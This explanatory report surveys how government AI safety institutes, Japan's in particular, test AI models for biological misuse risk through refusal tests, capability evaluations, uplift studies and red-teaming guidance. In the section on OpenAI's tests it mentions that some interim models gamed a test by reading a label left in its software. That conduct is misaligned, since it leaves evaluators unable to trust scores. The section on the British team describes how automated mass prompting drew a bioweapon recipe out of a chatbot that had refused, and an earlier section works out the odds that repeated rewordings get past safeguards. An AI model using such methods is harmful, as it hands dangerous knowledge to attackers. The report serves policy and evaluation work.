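# How AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France have handled biological misuse risk

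## AI safety institutes and the risk of biological misuse

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Some of these bodies now have "security" or "standards" in their names. They study several dangers, including biological misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to help develop, obtain or spread a harmful biological agent. British and American testers began this work early, and Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France took it up later through their own institutes.

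Japan's institute, J-AISI, opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. In May 2024, Singapore's government gave the role to the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which now works as SG AISI. Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 within the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the same acronym. Later that month, South Korea opened the Korea AISI within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, at the end of January 2025. INESIA coordinates existing state bodies and has no legal identity of its own. The prime minister's General Secretariat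 for Defence and National Security steers it together with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprises. All five countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members run joint tests. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025.

### Chatbots and biological design models

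Officials are concerned about two kinds of software. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is trained mostly on text. Officials fear it could help someone with little training by explaining the literature, planning the work and suggesting what to try when an experiment fails. A biological design model is trained on protein, DNA or RNA sequences and predicts, for instance, how a protein folds or what a mutation does. Using one well takes scientific skill, so the fear is that a trained person could design something worse than nature has produced. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate threat models with separate evidence.

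The separation between chatbots and biological design tools is weakening. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people could already reach protein-design tools through a chatbot, so less experienced users may come to operate software meant for specialists. They knew of no published outside assessment of a biological design model. They also described an academic group that tried to make a genome model safer by excluding from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. Anyone could retrain the model, and within weeks other scientists had trained it on such viruses.

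The right contents of a test depend on the attacker the tester has in mind. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to put pandemics first, because there may be few chances to stop an outbreak once it has begun. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, worry that existing tests neglect small extremist groups. They argue that people with low skill are more likely to attempt an attack and gain more from a model's help. Such people would also ask basic questions, as innocent beginners do, which makes dangerous users hard to identify.

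Besides knowledge, an attacker needs to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the agent. AI might help a great deal with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

### CBRN

Official documents rarely treat biology by itself, and most place it under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A United Nations commission included atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons in a single definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1948. Armies and emergency services handle the four together because all of them can require protective equipment, detection and decontamination. AI companies later adopted the category. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter protections that covered CBRN weapons as a group.

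The label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers very different hazards. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material that states guard closely, while a biological agent can multiply and some can spread from person to person. An institute that lists CBRN among its concerns may have tested for biological risk, for chemical risk alone, or for nothing yet. Developers also use tests for one hazard to judge another. OpenAI has a joint biological and chemical category and rates its models there mainly on biology tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

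### Refusal tests, capability evaluations and uplift studies

A refusal test measures how often a model declines a set of harmful requests, which may be plain or disguised. It is often part of red teaming, in which people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system so that its makers can fix it. The result describes one product's safeguards on the day of the test and can go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also offers a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable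 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). The same refusal test could give quite different scores for the two.

A capability evaluation measures what a model knows or can do in a hazardous field when it answers rather than refuses. It usually consists of exam questions or troubleshooting problems, with specialists' scores for comparison, and testers can repeat it on every new model. Total scores can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three-quarters of the questions on hands-on knowledge but correctly answers the rest, which together amount to fairly full instructions for one task. They add that the people who write such questions have never carried out an attack, and that question sets tend to leave out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or keeping the plan secret.

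Uplift is the extra success a person gains from an AI system compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift studies measure this by giving similar people the same task with and without the AI. This comes closest to what governments want to know, because much biological information is already on the open web and a model that only repeats it changes little. Good studies take time and money, and few exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, although OpenAI had run a 100-person study on an older model in 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The trial did not test laboratory work. Neither did *LLM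 Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave 57 novices questions and coding problems to solve at a computer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the results fit together. A tester sends a model 100 hazardous requests, and it refuses 95. The tester then gives a version with the refusals switched off 100 knowledge questions, and it answers 60 correctly, where specialists average 40. Both results are possible because the model has the knowledge but its safeguards usually block hazardous requests. How well the safeguards work depends on how persistent the user is. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 rewordings would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a persistent user, so the figure is only an illustration.

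Now suppose the tester can access only the public version. It declines 30 of the same 100 questions and answers 35 of the other 70 correctly. With a score of 35, it looks weaker than the specialists. If the tester counts every refusal as a correct answer, the score rises to 65, which is an upper limit. The true figure of 60 lies between the two. Only an uplift study could show whether a beginner with this model would get further in a laboratory than a beginner with a search engine.

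### The dispute over the size of the risk

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published studies in December 2024 and found them few, often speculative and weak in method. In an early exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers who ran it drew alarming conclusions but did not compare the chatbots with the ordinary internet. Later studies by RAND, with 45 people, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant gain from using the models, though samples of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. The reviewers concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk, but they did not rule out risk from later ones. They called for research on every step from intending an attack to releasing a biological agent.

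A year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that the danger already existed. They also examined 2024 models (Llama 3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In dialogues, all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus, a test case that Brent and McKelvey think applies to other viruses.

Both sides considered much the same generation of models, so they disagree mostly about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning the hands-on skill that laboratory workers pick up from practice and from one another. If an attacker needs that skill, a chatbot's text will give a beginner only limited help. Brent and McKelvey think its importance is exaggerated. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses for a bomb, and they argue that safety assessments that rely on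 tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. However, their own evidence is a set of conversations, which shows that the models could give correct instructions but not whether a beginner could carry them out or could have found them elsewhere.

In the largest experiment on that point, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared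 with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the team estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a credible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

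The detailed results don't fit well with the view that tacit knowledge keeps beginners out. The team had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but 55.3% of participants without AI and 68.8% of those with it succeeded. Both groups did badly at assembling DNA. In the AI group, this was partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, mistakes that newer models may not make. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst case, and the models they tested are several generations old.

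### What developers reported in 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models could bring "novice uplift", enabling people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had activated its stricter protections a month earlier because it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 could provide such help. Both companies now treat their best models as capable of providing it.

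OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, provides the most detailed public figures. OpenAI rates Astra "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI bases this rating mainly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with a pass mark based on human experts' scores. Because Astra refuses many of the questions, OpenAI also reports a second score that counts refusals as successes.

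| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Expert-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores below the experts before adjustment for refusals and above them after it. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be close to saturation, where they no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may retire both. It calls the High rating precautionary and says further laboratory uplift studies could change it.

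OpenAI's next level, "Critical", is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level. In most of them, the model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them. Such tests are hard to write, and OpenAI dropped an older one partly because some interim versions of its models had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many candidate answers were right.

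Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, which the company explains as capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Anthropic is now asking whether a model can replace rare specialists or greatly speed up their work, a threshold it calls CB-2. In September 2026, it judged with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold.

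The company had expert teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on difficult research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the bacterial-virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task could not be done without Mythos in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

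Trials with beginners reveal little about trained users, who have also turned up in real cases. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but he complains that the company has never made clear what test result would cross it. The developer chooses the test and decides, after seeing the scores, whether they are high enough to matter. A government that wants an independent assessment needs someone who can run such a test and judge the answers.

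## What counts as an institute's own biosecurity expertise

To judge a model's answers about biology, an institute needs biologists. It also needs questions that the model did not meet in training, and a safe place to keep any questions and answers that could help an attacker. An institute has in-house biosecurity expertise when it controls all of these and can use them without a foreign partner. Outsiders cannot see most of this directly, but they can look for six signs:

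- a named team, or named people, with training in biology or biosecurity
- test questions or laboratory studies that the institute controls
- secure handling of hazardous information, such as staff vetting and computers cleared for secret work
- access to models before their release
- published results of biological tests
- a route by which results reach someone in government who can act on them

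Staff, test material and secure handling make up an institute's expertise. The other signs show whether it can use that expertise. Early access matters because a developer can still change a model before releasing it to the public. But early access alone is of little use in biology, because an institute without specialists could not tell sound laboratory advice from advice that is plausible but wrong.

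A job advertisement that requires deep knowledge of biology and a high security clearance is better evidence of biosecurity work than a team's name. An institute can name a team without doing the work, but it would have little reason to advertise for such a specialist. The kind of specialist also matters. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary on the US government's 2025 AI strategy, urges agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology instead of leaving biosecurity tests to generalists.

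### Other ways to cover the subject

An institute without its own specialists may send its biological questions to another body in the same government, such as a defence laboratory or public health agency. These bodies have long employed experts on dangerous pathogens, so this might be a sensible choice for a small institute, but it does not give the institute expertise of its own.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI testing centre, also works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 assigns NIST to write standards and test protocols for that screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). This work requires knowledge of dangerous sequences, but the screening checks DNA suppliers and their customers, so doing this work does not show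 that anyone at NIST has tested a chatbot.

Other institutes borrow expertise from a foreign partner. They may use its test questions, send staff to learn from it or rely on its results. One way to tell whether an institute has expertise of its own is to ask what it could still do if the partner withdrew. Unless its staff had learned to write their own questions, it could keep testing only until the partner's questions leaked or became too easy.

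In a pooled test, several institutes divide the work and share the results. Each learns something it could not have learned alone, but a good joint report does not prove that every member could do every part. If one institute writes the biology questions and another translates them, only the first has shown biosecurity expertise.

An institute may also do no work on biological risk. That can be reasonable for a body of 30 people whose government worries more about fraud or unreliable medical chatbots, but outsiders may be unable to tell such an institute from one that keeps its biology work secret.

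These arrangements often overlap. Even the British institute, which has the strongest claim to in-house expertise, uses other government bodies and outside laboratories.

### The British team

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a chemical and biological team, Chem-Bio. In the summer of 2026 the team was looking for a scientist to study biological design models. The advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, describes a team in which virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts work with machine-learning researchers, behavioural scientists and weapons policy specialists. The recruit would examine whether a model's predictions hold up in real experiments, with help from outside laboratories where needed. They would also research safeguards for these models, such as restricting who can use them.

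The post requires Developed Vetting, a strict British security clearance that typically calls for about ten years' UK residence. A second advertised job, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, includes joint technical work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the UK Health Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence, as well as access to computers for classified work. Because the British team has its own virologists, it can check what these partners tell it and decide for itself what to test next.

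The team also studies uplift. An older job advertisement, from when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute, was for a scientist to measure how much AI tools help beginners and experts. The programme included online studies and randomised trials in laboratories.

Developers give the institute models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Six days after the announcement, the institute published findings that helped people judge the model's hacking ability. These findings show that the institute had access to the model, but not that it tested for biological risks.

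The same article describes a test that did involve biology. Four of the institute's experts asked an unnamed chatbot for help with making a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. This tested whether the chatbot would keep refusing. A red team of computer scientists could have run the whole test, but only a specialist could have judged whether the recipe would work.

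The institute has a short route to decision-makers. It is part of a government department and advertises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and the Chem-Bio team has separate colleagues whose job is to get its results used. But The New York Times points out that the institute has no regulatory power. Developers also do not tell it how they train their models. It can warn a minister or a company, but either may ignore the warning.

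The British record is weakest on publication. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes its work on hacking: more than 80 automated tests, sessions in which experts probe a model by hand, and plans for uplift studies. "Dual-use science", the heading that includes biology, gets one line and a footnote stating that the document will not go into it. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave headline findings on chemistry and biology, but the test questions remain private.

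### The American centre

The American body opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had changed its name again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US AI Safety Institute took an early interest in biological design models. In October 2024, MeriTalk reported, it asked the public for advice on testing "chem-bio" models, a term that also covers chemical design tools. It asked how to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, what safety rules should apply when such models work together, and how they might affect biodefence. Respondents had until 3 December. The request shows that officials had noticed a problem, but not that they could test for it, and the respondents may have known more about it than they did.

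In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested jointly before Anthropic released it. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. Anthropic has since released far stronger models, so the scores are now of historical interest. The exercise is still a useful example of two institutes pooling their work when each had tests to contribute.

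The 2025 AI strategy put the centre in charge of testing leading models for national security risks, alongside agencies with biological expertise. Hopkins welcomed this but warned against running dozens of costly biological tests, because the centre could not sustain them and they might draw attention to lesser dangers. Like Pannu and colleagues, she wanted it to put pandemics first. She also thought it should test a very small number of biological design models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposed that the centre lead tests of such models, with support from TRAINS, a task force of federal agencies, and from the international network of institutes.

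The centre had at least some staff working on biological risk. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, briefed centre staff "working on bio-related standards". That description doesn't show how many there were or whether they could run a test themselves.

Much of the centre's expertise appears to come from contractors. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025), a Texas consulting firm, announced an agreement that lets the centre order tests of AI models' knowledge and capabilities in chemistry and biology. The firm offers laboratory studies of uplift and red teaming by its own threat experts. The agreement allows up to $3 million in spending, equal to 30% of the centre's annual budget, but the announcement does not show that the centre has ordered anything.

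An institute that hires a contractor for biosecurity work can insist on controlling the questions, whereas a foreign institute sets its own priorities. But the hiring institute still needs someone on its own staff who can specify a good test and notice when the contractor makes a mistake.

One product of this approach is DualChem, a set of 600 questions published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the centre worked on it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. Scale ran DualChem on about 30 models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so DualChem is not evidence of biological testing. The two subjects overlap, however,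 and Scale's research lead gave the making of a protein as an example of the kind of question DualChem contains.

In May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

The public has seen less of the results. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST still publishes advice on methods. On 24 November, it released a draft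 guide to measuring uplift and asked for comments by 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

Meanwhile, the route from the centre to decision-makers has become shorter. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing another outlet, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News describes a looser arrangement in which officials report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House could tone down or suppress findings, including those about biological weapons. Others think the centre will gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be true, but getting a result to the president's advisers quickly is of limited use if outsiders can't tell whether the advisers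 have changed it.

### Staff and budgets

Official Japanese documents compare several of these bodies but give different staff numbers for the American centre. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives about 60 as of March 2026. *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides from May 2026, gives about 30 and a target of 80. The slides date the figure of 30 to 2024, so the centre may have grown in between, although it has also lost staff since.

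British staffing figures also conflict. The Japanese slides list more than 200 staff in September 2025, 90 of them specialists, while The New York Times reported roughly 100 in May 2026. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, though it does not say so.

The Japanese comparisons leave out South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre started in 2022 with S$50 million, two years before it took on the role of AI safety institute, so not all of that money was for AI safety. A dash in the table means only that these sources contain no figure, though the institute may well have published one.

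| Body | Staff | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Over 200 (September 2025); roughly 100 (May 2026) | £100 million at the start; £360 million in government backing (May 2026) | 齊藤; The New York Times |
| US centre (CAISSI) | About 30 (2024); about 60 (March 2026) | $10 million (fiscal 2024); up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 齊藤; Japan AI Safety Institute; Roll Call |
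| J-AISI | 31, including people with other posts (May 2026) | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | 齊藤 |
| Korea AISI | — | — | — |
| Canada's CAISI | — | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | 2024 federal budget |
| SG AISI | — | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre (2022) | Launch announcement |
| INESIA | Existing state bodies supply the staff | — | — |

The sums cover different periods, so they can be compared only roughly. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The £360 million must therefore cover several years. At the exchange rates in the Japanese slides, J-AISI's ¥380 million is about a quarter of the American budget for 2024 and about 2% of Britain's initial funding.

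American funding may rise under a bill before Congress that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal until lawmakers better understood what the centre needs. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

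These totals don't show how many people work on biology. J-AISI, which plans to grow towards the size of the British institute, has six teams. None has biology in its name, though the technology team may include a biologist. A large institute might have hundreds of engineers and nobody who has ever grown a virus. Three or four experienced specialists with their own questions and a secure room would count for more than either, but they would struggle to run a laboratory trial.

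### Why silence is weak evidence

An institute that tests for biological misuse has good reasons to keep that work confidential. Detailed results could tell an attacker which model to use and which requests get past its safeguards. Test questions lose their value soon after publication, because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Where defence bodies take part, even the choice of what to test may be secret, since it would reveal which threats worry the government.

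Governments also withhold documents that contain no biology. In November 2026 the US administration declined to give a non-profit key papers on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An outsider relying only on published reports might conclude that American testing had shrunk in 2026, although the centre signed agreements that year to test more companies' models.

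An institute that publishes nothing about testing for biological misuse may still be doing it, and the chance of that depends on how common secrecy is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 institutes test for biological misuse and 30 of those keep the work entirely secret. The 50 that do no testing have nothing to publish, so 80 institutes are silent, and the chance that a silent one is testing is 30 in 80, or about 38%. If only 5 of the 50 testers kept everything secret, the chance would fall to 5 in 55, or about 9%.

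Silence about biology is therefore stronger evidence of inactivity when an institute usually publishes its work. But openness about other subjects is an imperfect guide, because the British institute describes its tests of hacking at length and withholds most of its biology work. Its biology team can still be detected because it has to advertise for scientists, state the clearance they need and name the agencies they will work with. If an institute's job advertisements, contracts, budgets and partners' reports don't mention biology either, it is more likely, though still not certain, that the institute does little work on it.

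If an institute in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore or France has no public record of biological testing, that shows only that no test has come to light, not that the institute has done none. The institute also gets no credit for expertise, since otherwise any institute could claim a secret programme by publishing nothing. Concluding that an institute does not work on biology requires positive evidence, such as a remit that excludes the subject or an official statement that another body handles it.

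## Naming a hazard in guidance versus measuring it: Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has put much of its effort into guidance for companies. Its central document is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), which managers at firms that develop or supply AI systems can use to plan their own tests. Version 1.10, from March 2025, has ten headings, including privacy, fairness and data quality. Biological weapons come up under "Control of Toxic Output", where J-AISI gives two examples of harmful information. One is information that could help with cyberattacks, terrorism and other crimes, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is information that could distress users, such as discriminatory language. Testers request such information and check that the system refuses or leaves it out of its answer.

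A system passes this refusal test if it refuses or if its answer contains nothing harmful. A system that can answer difficult virology questions but refuses to could therefore get the same result as one that can't answer them. That difference matters a lot to a government worried about biological weapons, though hardly at all to a company checking a product before launch.

J-AISI leaves the details to the company. The guide has no set of CBRN questions and no pass mark, and J-AISI does not advise companies to consult a biologist. For tests in general, it suggests automating the scoring, either with a program that searches the answers for forbidden words or phrases or with a second language model that judges them. Word lists work poorly for biology because dangerous instructions may consist of ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A second model can take account of meaning, but someone with the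 right training still has to check its judgements. J-AISI also recommends a toxicity score, which rates how aggressive or otherwise harmful a text is. If the score mostly reflects aggressive language, a calm and accurate answer about a dangerous pathogen could be rated as harmless.

J-AISI also does not tell companies to give the worst outcomes extra weight. If a company tested a system with 1,000 harmful requests, 10 of them about biology, and the system answered only those 10, its refusal rate would be 99%.

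Under "Data Quality", J-AISI also asks whether the training data contain information that could help with cyberattacks or terrorism. The question doesn't mention biology, but a developer could take it as a reason to leave out papers on dangerous pathogens, much as one academic group left certain viruses out of the training data for its genome model. A firm that builds its product on another company's model can't choose what that model was trained on.

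Biological design models are outside the guide's main subject, which is systems built on large language models. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences doesn't fit J-AISI's definition of these systems. J-AISI says readers may apply some of the headings to other kinds of AI, but the guide includes no test for a biological design model.

### Harm to the user and harm to everyone else

In version 1.10, J-AISI focuses on the direct effects an AI system can have on its end users. Its examples are discrimination caused by a biased answer and psychological harm caused by offensive language.

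This scope suits a bank adding a chatbot to its website, but it suits biological misuse poorly because the end user is the attacker. A company that looked only at its users would miss the harm, since an attacker who gets a correct, polite and unbiased answer has no complaint and the victims have never used the system. The victims may live in another country and may be harmed months after the conversation.

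The two kinds of harm also need different tests. A tester can usually tell whether an answer is insulting or biased by reading it, but finding out whether it puts the public in danger would require something like an uplift study, which is far beyond the means of most companies that would use the guide.

J-AISI justifies the heading on toxic output partly by the need to protect the lives and property of end users and "other stakeholders", and it warns that people may deliberately use a system to obtain harmful information. The CBRN item therefore goes beyond the guide's main scope. J-AISI calls effects on the rest of society "socio-technical problems". It considers them important but leaves them for later, saying that experts in Japan and abroad are still debating how to evaluate them.

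### The guide from 2024 to 2026

The CBRN item was already in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), the Japanese edition of 25 September 2024. J-AISI has revised the guide twice since then. The latest edition, version 1.20 (2026), mentions CBRN once, in the same list and in exactly the same words as in 2024.

| Version | Date | Main addition | Effects in scope | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
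| 1.01 | September 2024 | — | Mainly direct effects on end users | One list item, a refusal test |
| 1.10 | March 2025 | Systems that handle images | Mainly direct effects on end users | Unchanged |
| 1.20 | July 2026 | AI agents | Direct effects on end users and on connected networks, databases and services; indirect effects of agents where appropriate | Unchanged |

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) based the revisions on literature searches, according to its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド 概要* (2026), a slide summary of the guide's latest version. For the March 2025 edition, it looked for papers from 2022 onwards, mostly in AI journals and conferences, with keywords such as "AI safety", "multimodal" and "security". A search like that would find papers on new ways to trick a model with pictures but few papers by biosecurity specialists.

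One item from that search could still matter in biology. J-AISI asks whether a system can handle a text and an image that look harmless separately but become harmful together. For example, someone might photograph a failed experiment and ask in neutral language what went wrong. One of OpenAI's main biology tests has models troubleshoot virology experiments using images. J-AISI explains its item only in general terms and doesn't apply it to laboratory work.

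The July 2026 revision was larger and focused on AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, often using outside software. J-AISI collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents and sorted them by the part of the agent where the problem arises and by the harm that could follow. It then added two headings on monitoring and controlling agents, and added questions about agents to most of the existing headings, including the one on toxic output.

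J-AISI now warns in its guidance that misuse of an agent could do more damage than misuse of an ordinary chatbot, because an agent can use tools and complete many steps alone. That applies to biology, where an attacker has to plan, obtain materials and solve problems. But the examples of misuse in an appendix are phishing, malware, disinformation and deepfakes. Physical injury has a separate entry about agents that operate machinery.

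Some of the new checks could hinder a biological attacker, even though J-AISI wrote them for other purposes. J-AISI advises companies to check whether their agents can detect and block harmful information in exchanges with the outside world, and to make sure a person can step in when an agent attempts a high-risk task, such as buying goods automatically or signing up for a service. Ordering laboratory supplies would presumably count as a high-risk task.

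The weakness is that J-AISI mostly considers an agent that departs from its user's wishes. A user who wanted to make a weapon would let the agent continue. Human control would protect the public only if somebody at the company could see what the agent was doing and stop it.

The scope has also widened, but it still doesn't clearly cover a mass-casualty attack such as a deliberate outbreak of disease. It now includes direct effects on the networks, databases and services that a system connects to. For agents, J-AISI also considers indirect effects "as appropriate". In the summary, however, it still separates the effects in scope from those on surrounding people and society.

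Anthropic and OpenAI became more worried about biological risks while J-AISI was revising the guide. The foreign documents J-AISI used for the guide also included NIST's risk profile for generative AI, which has a separate section on CBRN. J-AISI could have advised developers of the most capable models to seek specialist testing, or at least given biology its own item.

A short entry makes sense because most companies that read the guide could not run anything harder than a refusal test, and a public document is a bad place for detailed questions about pathogens. J-AISI also says its headings are not exhaustive. The guide is therefore reasonable advice for an ordinary business, but it is weak evidence of what J-AISI itself can measure, because an institute can list "CBRN" without having any test questions.

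### The red teaming guide

J-AISI published a companion guide to red teaming in September 2024. It expanded the guide in March 2025 after trying the method on a system that looks up documents before it answers (Japan AI Safety Institute, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド*, 2024). The trial went beyond general advice because J-AISI could show companies the procedure and paperwork from an actual exercise.

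The English version of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps, from the decision to form a team to the follow-up after repairs. J-AISI defines red teaming as checking a company's defences from the viewpoint of people who attack AI systems. The things to protect include the model, its training data and its source code. In biological misuse, by contrast, the attacker uses the AI system to harm the public.

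The two problems overlap when an attacker words a request so that the system ignores its restrictions. J-AISI describes several such techniques and uses a phishing email as its example of the forbidden output. The same techniques could draw out biological information. In step 6, the team chooses which headings of the evaluation guide to test, so the company can decide whether to test "Control of Toxic Output" and include CBRN requests.

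J-AISI advises testers to consult people who know the field where the product will be used. For a healthcare system, it suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers. A company following the same advice for an AI laboratory assistant would consult a biologist, but would have to find one itself.

Much of the method would carry over to biology. J-AISI points out that a model may give different answers to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. It tells testers to decide in advance how many times to repeat an attack and what counts as success. It also warns that a system may withstand every attack in an exercise and still fail against a real one. Judging whether an attack has succeeded would be harder in biology because it takes a specialist, whereas almost anyone can recognise a successful phishing email.

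### Software and benchmarks

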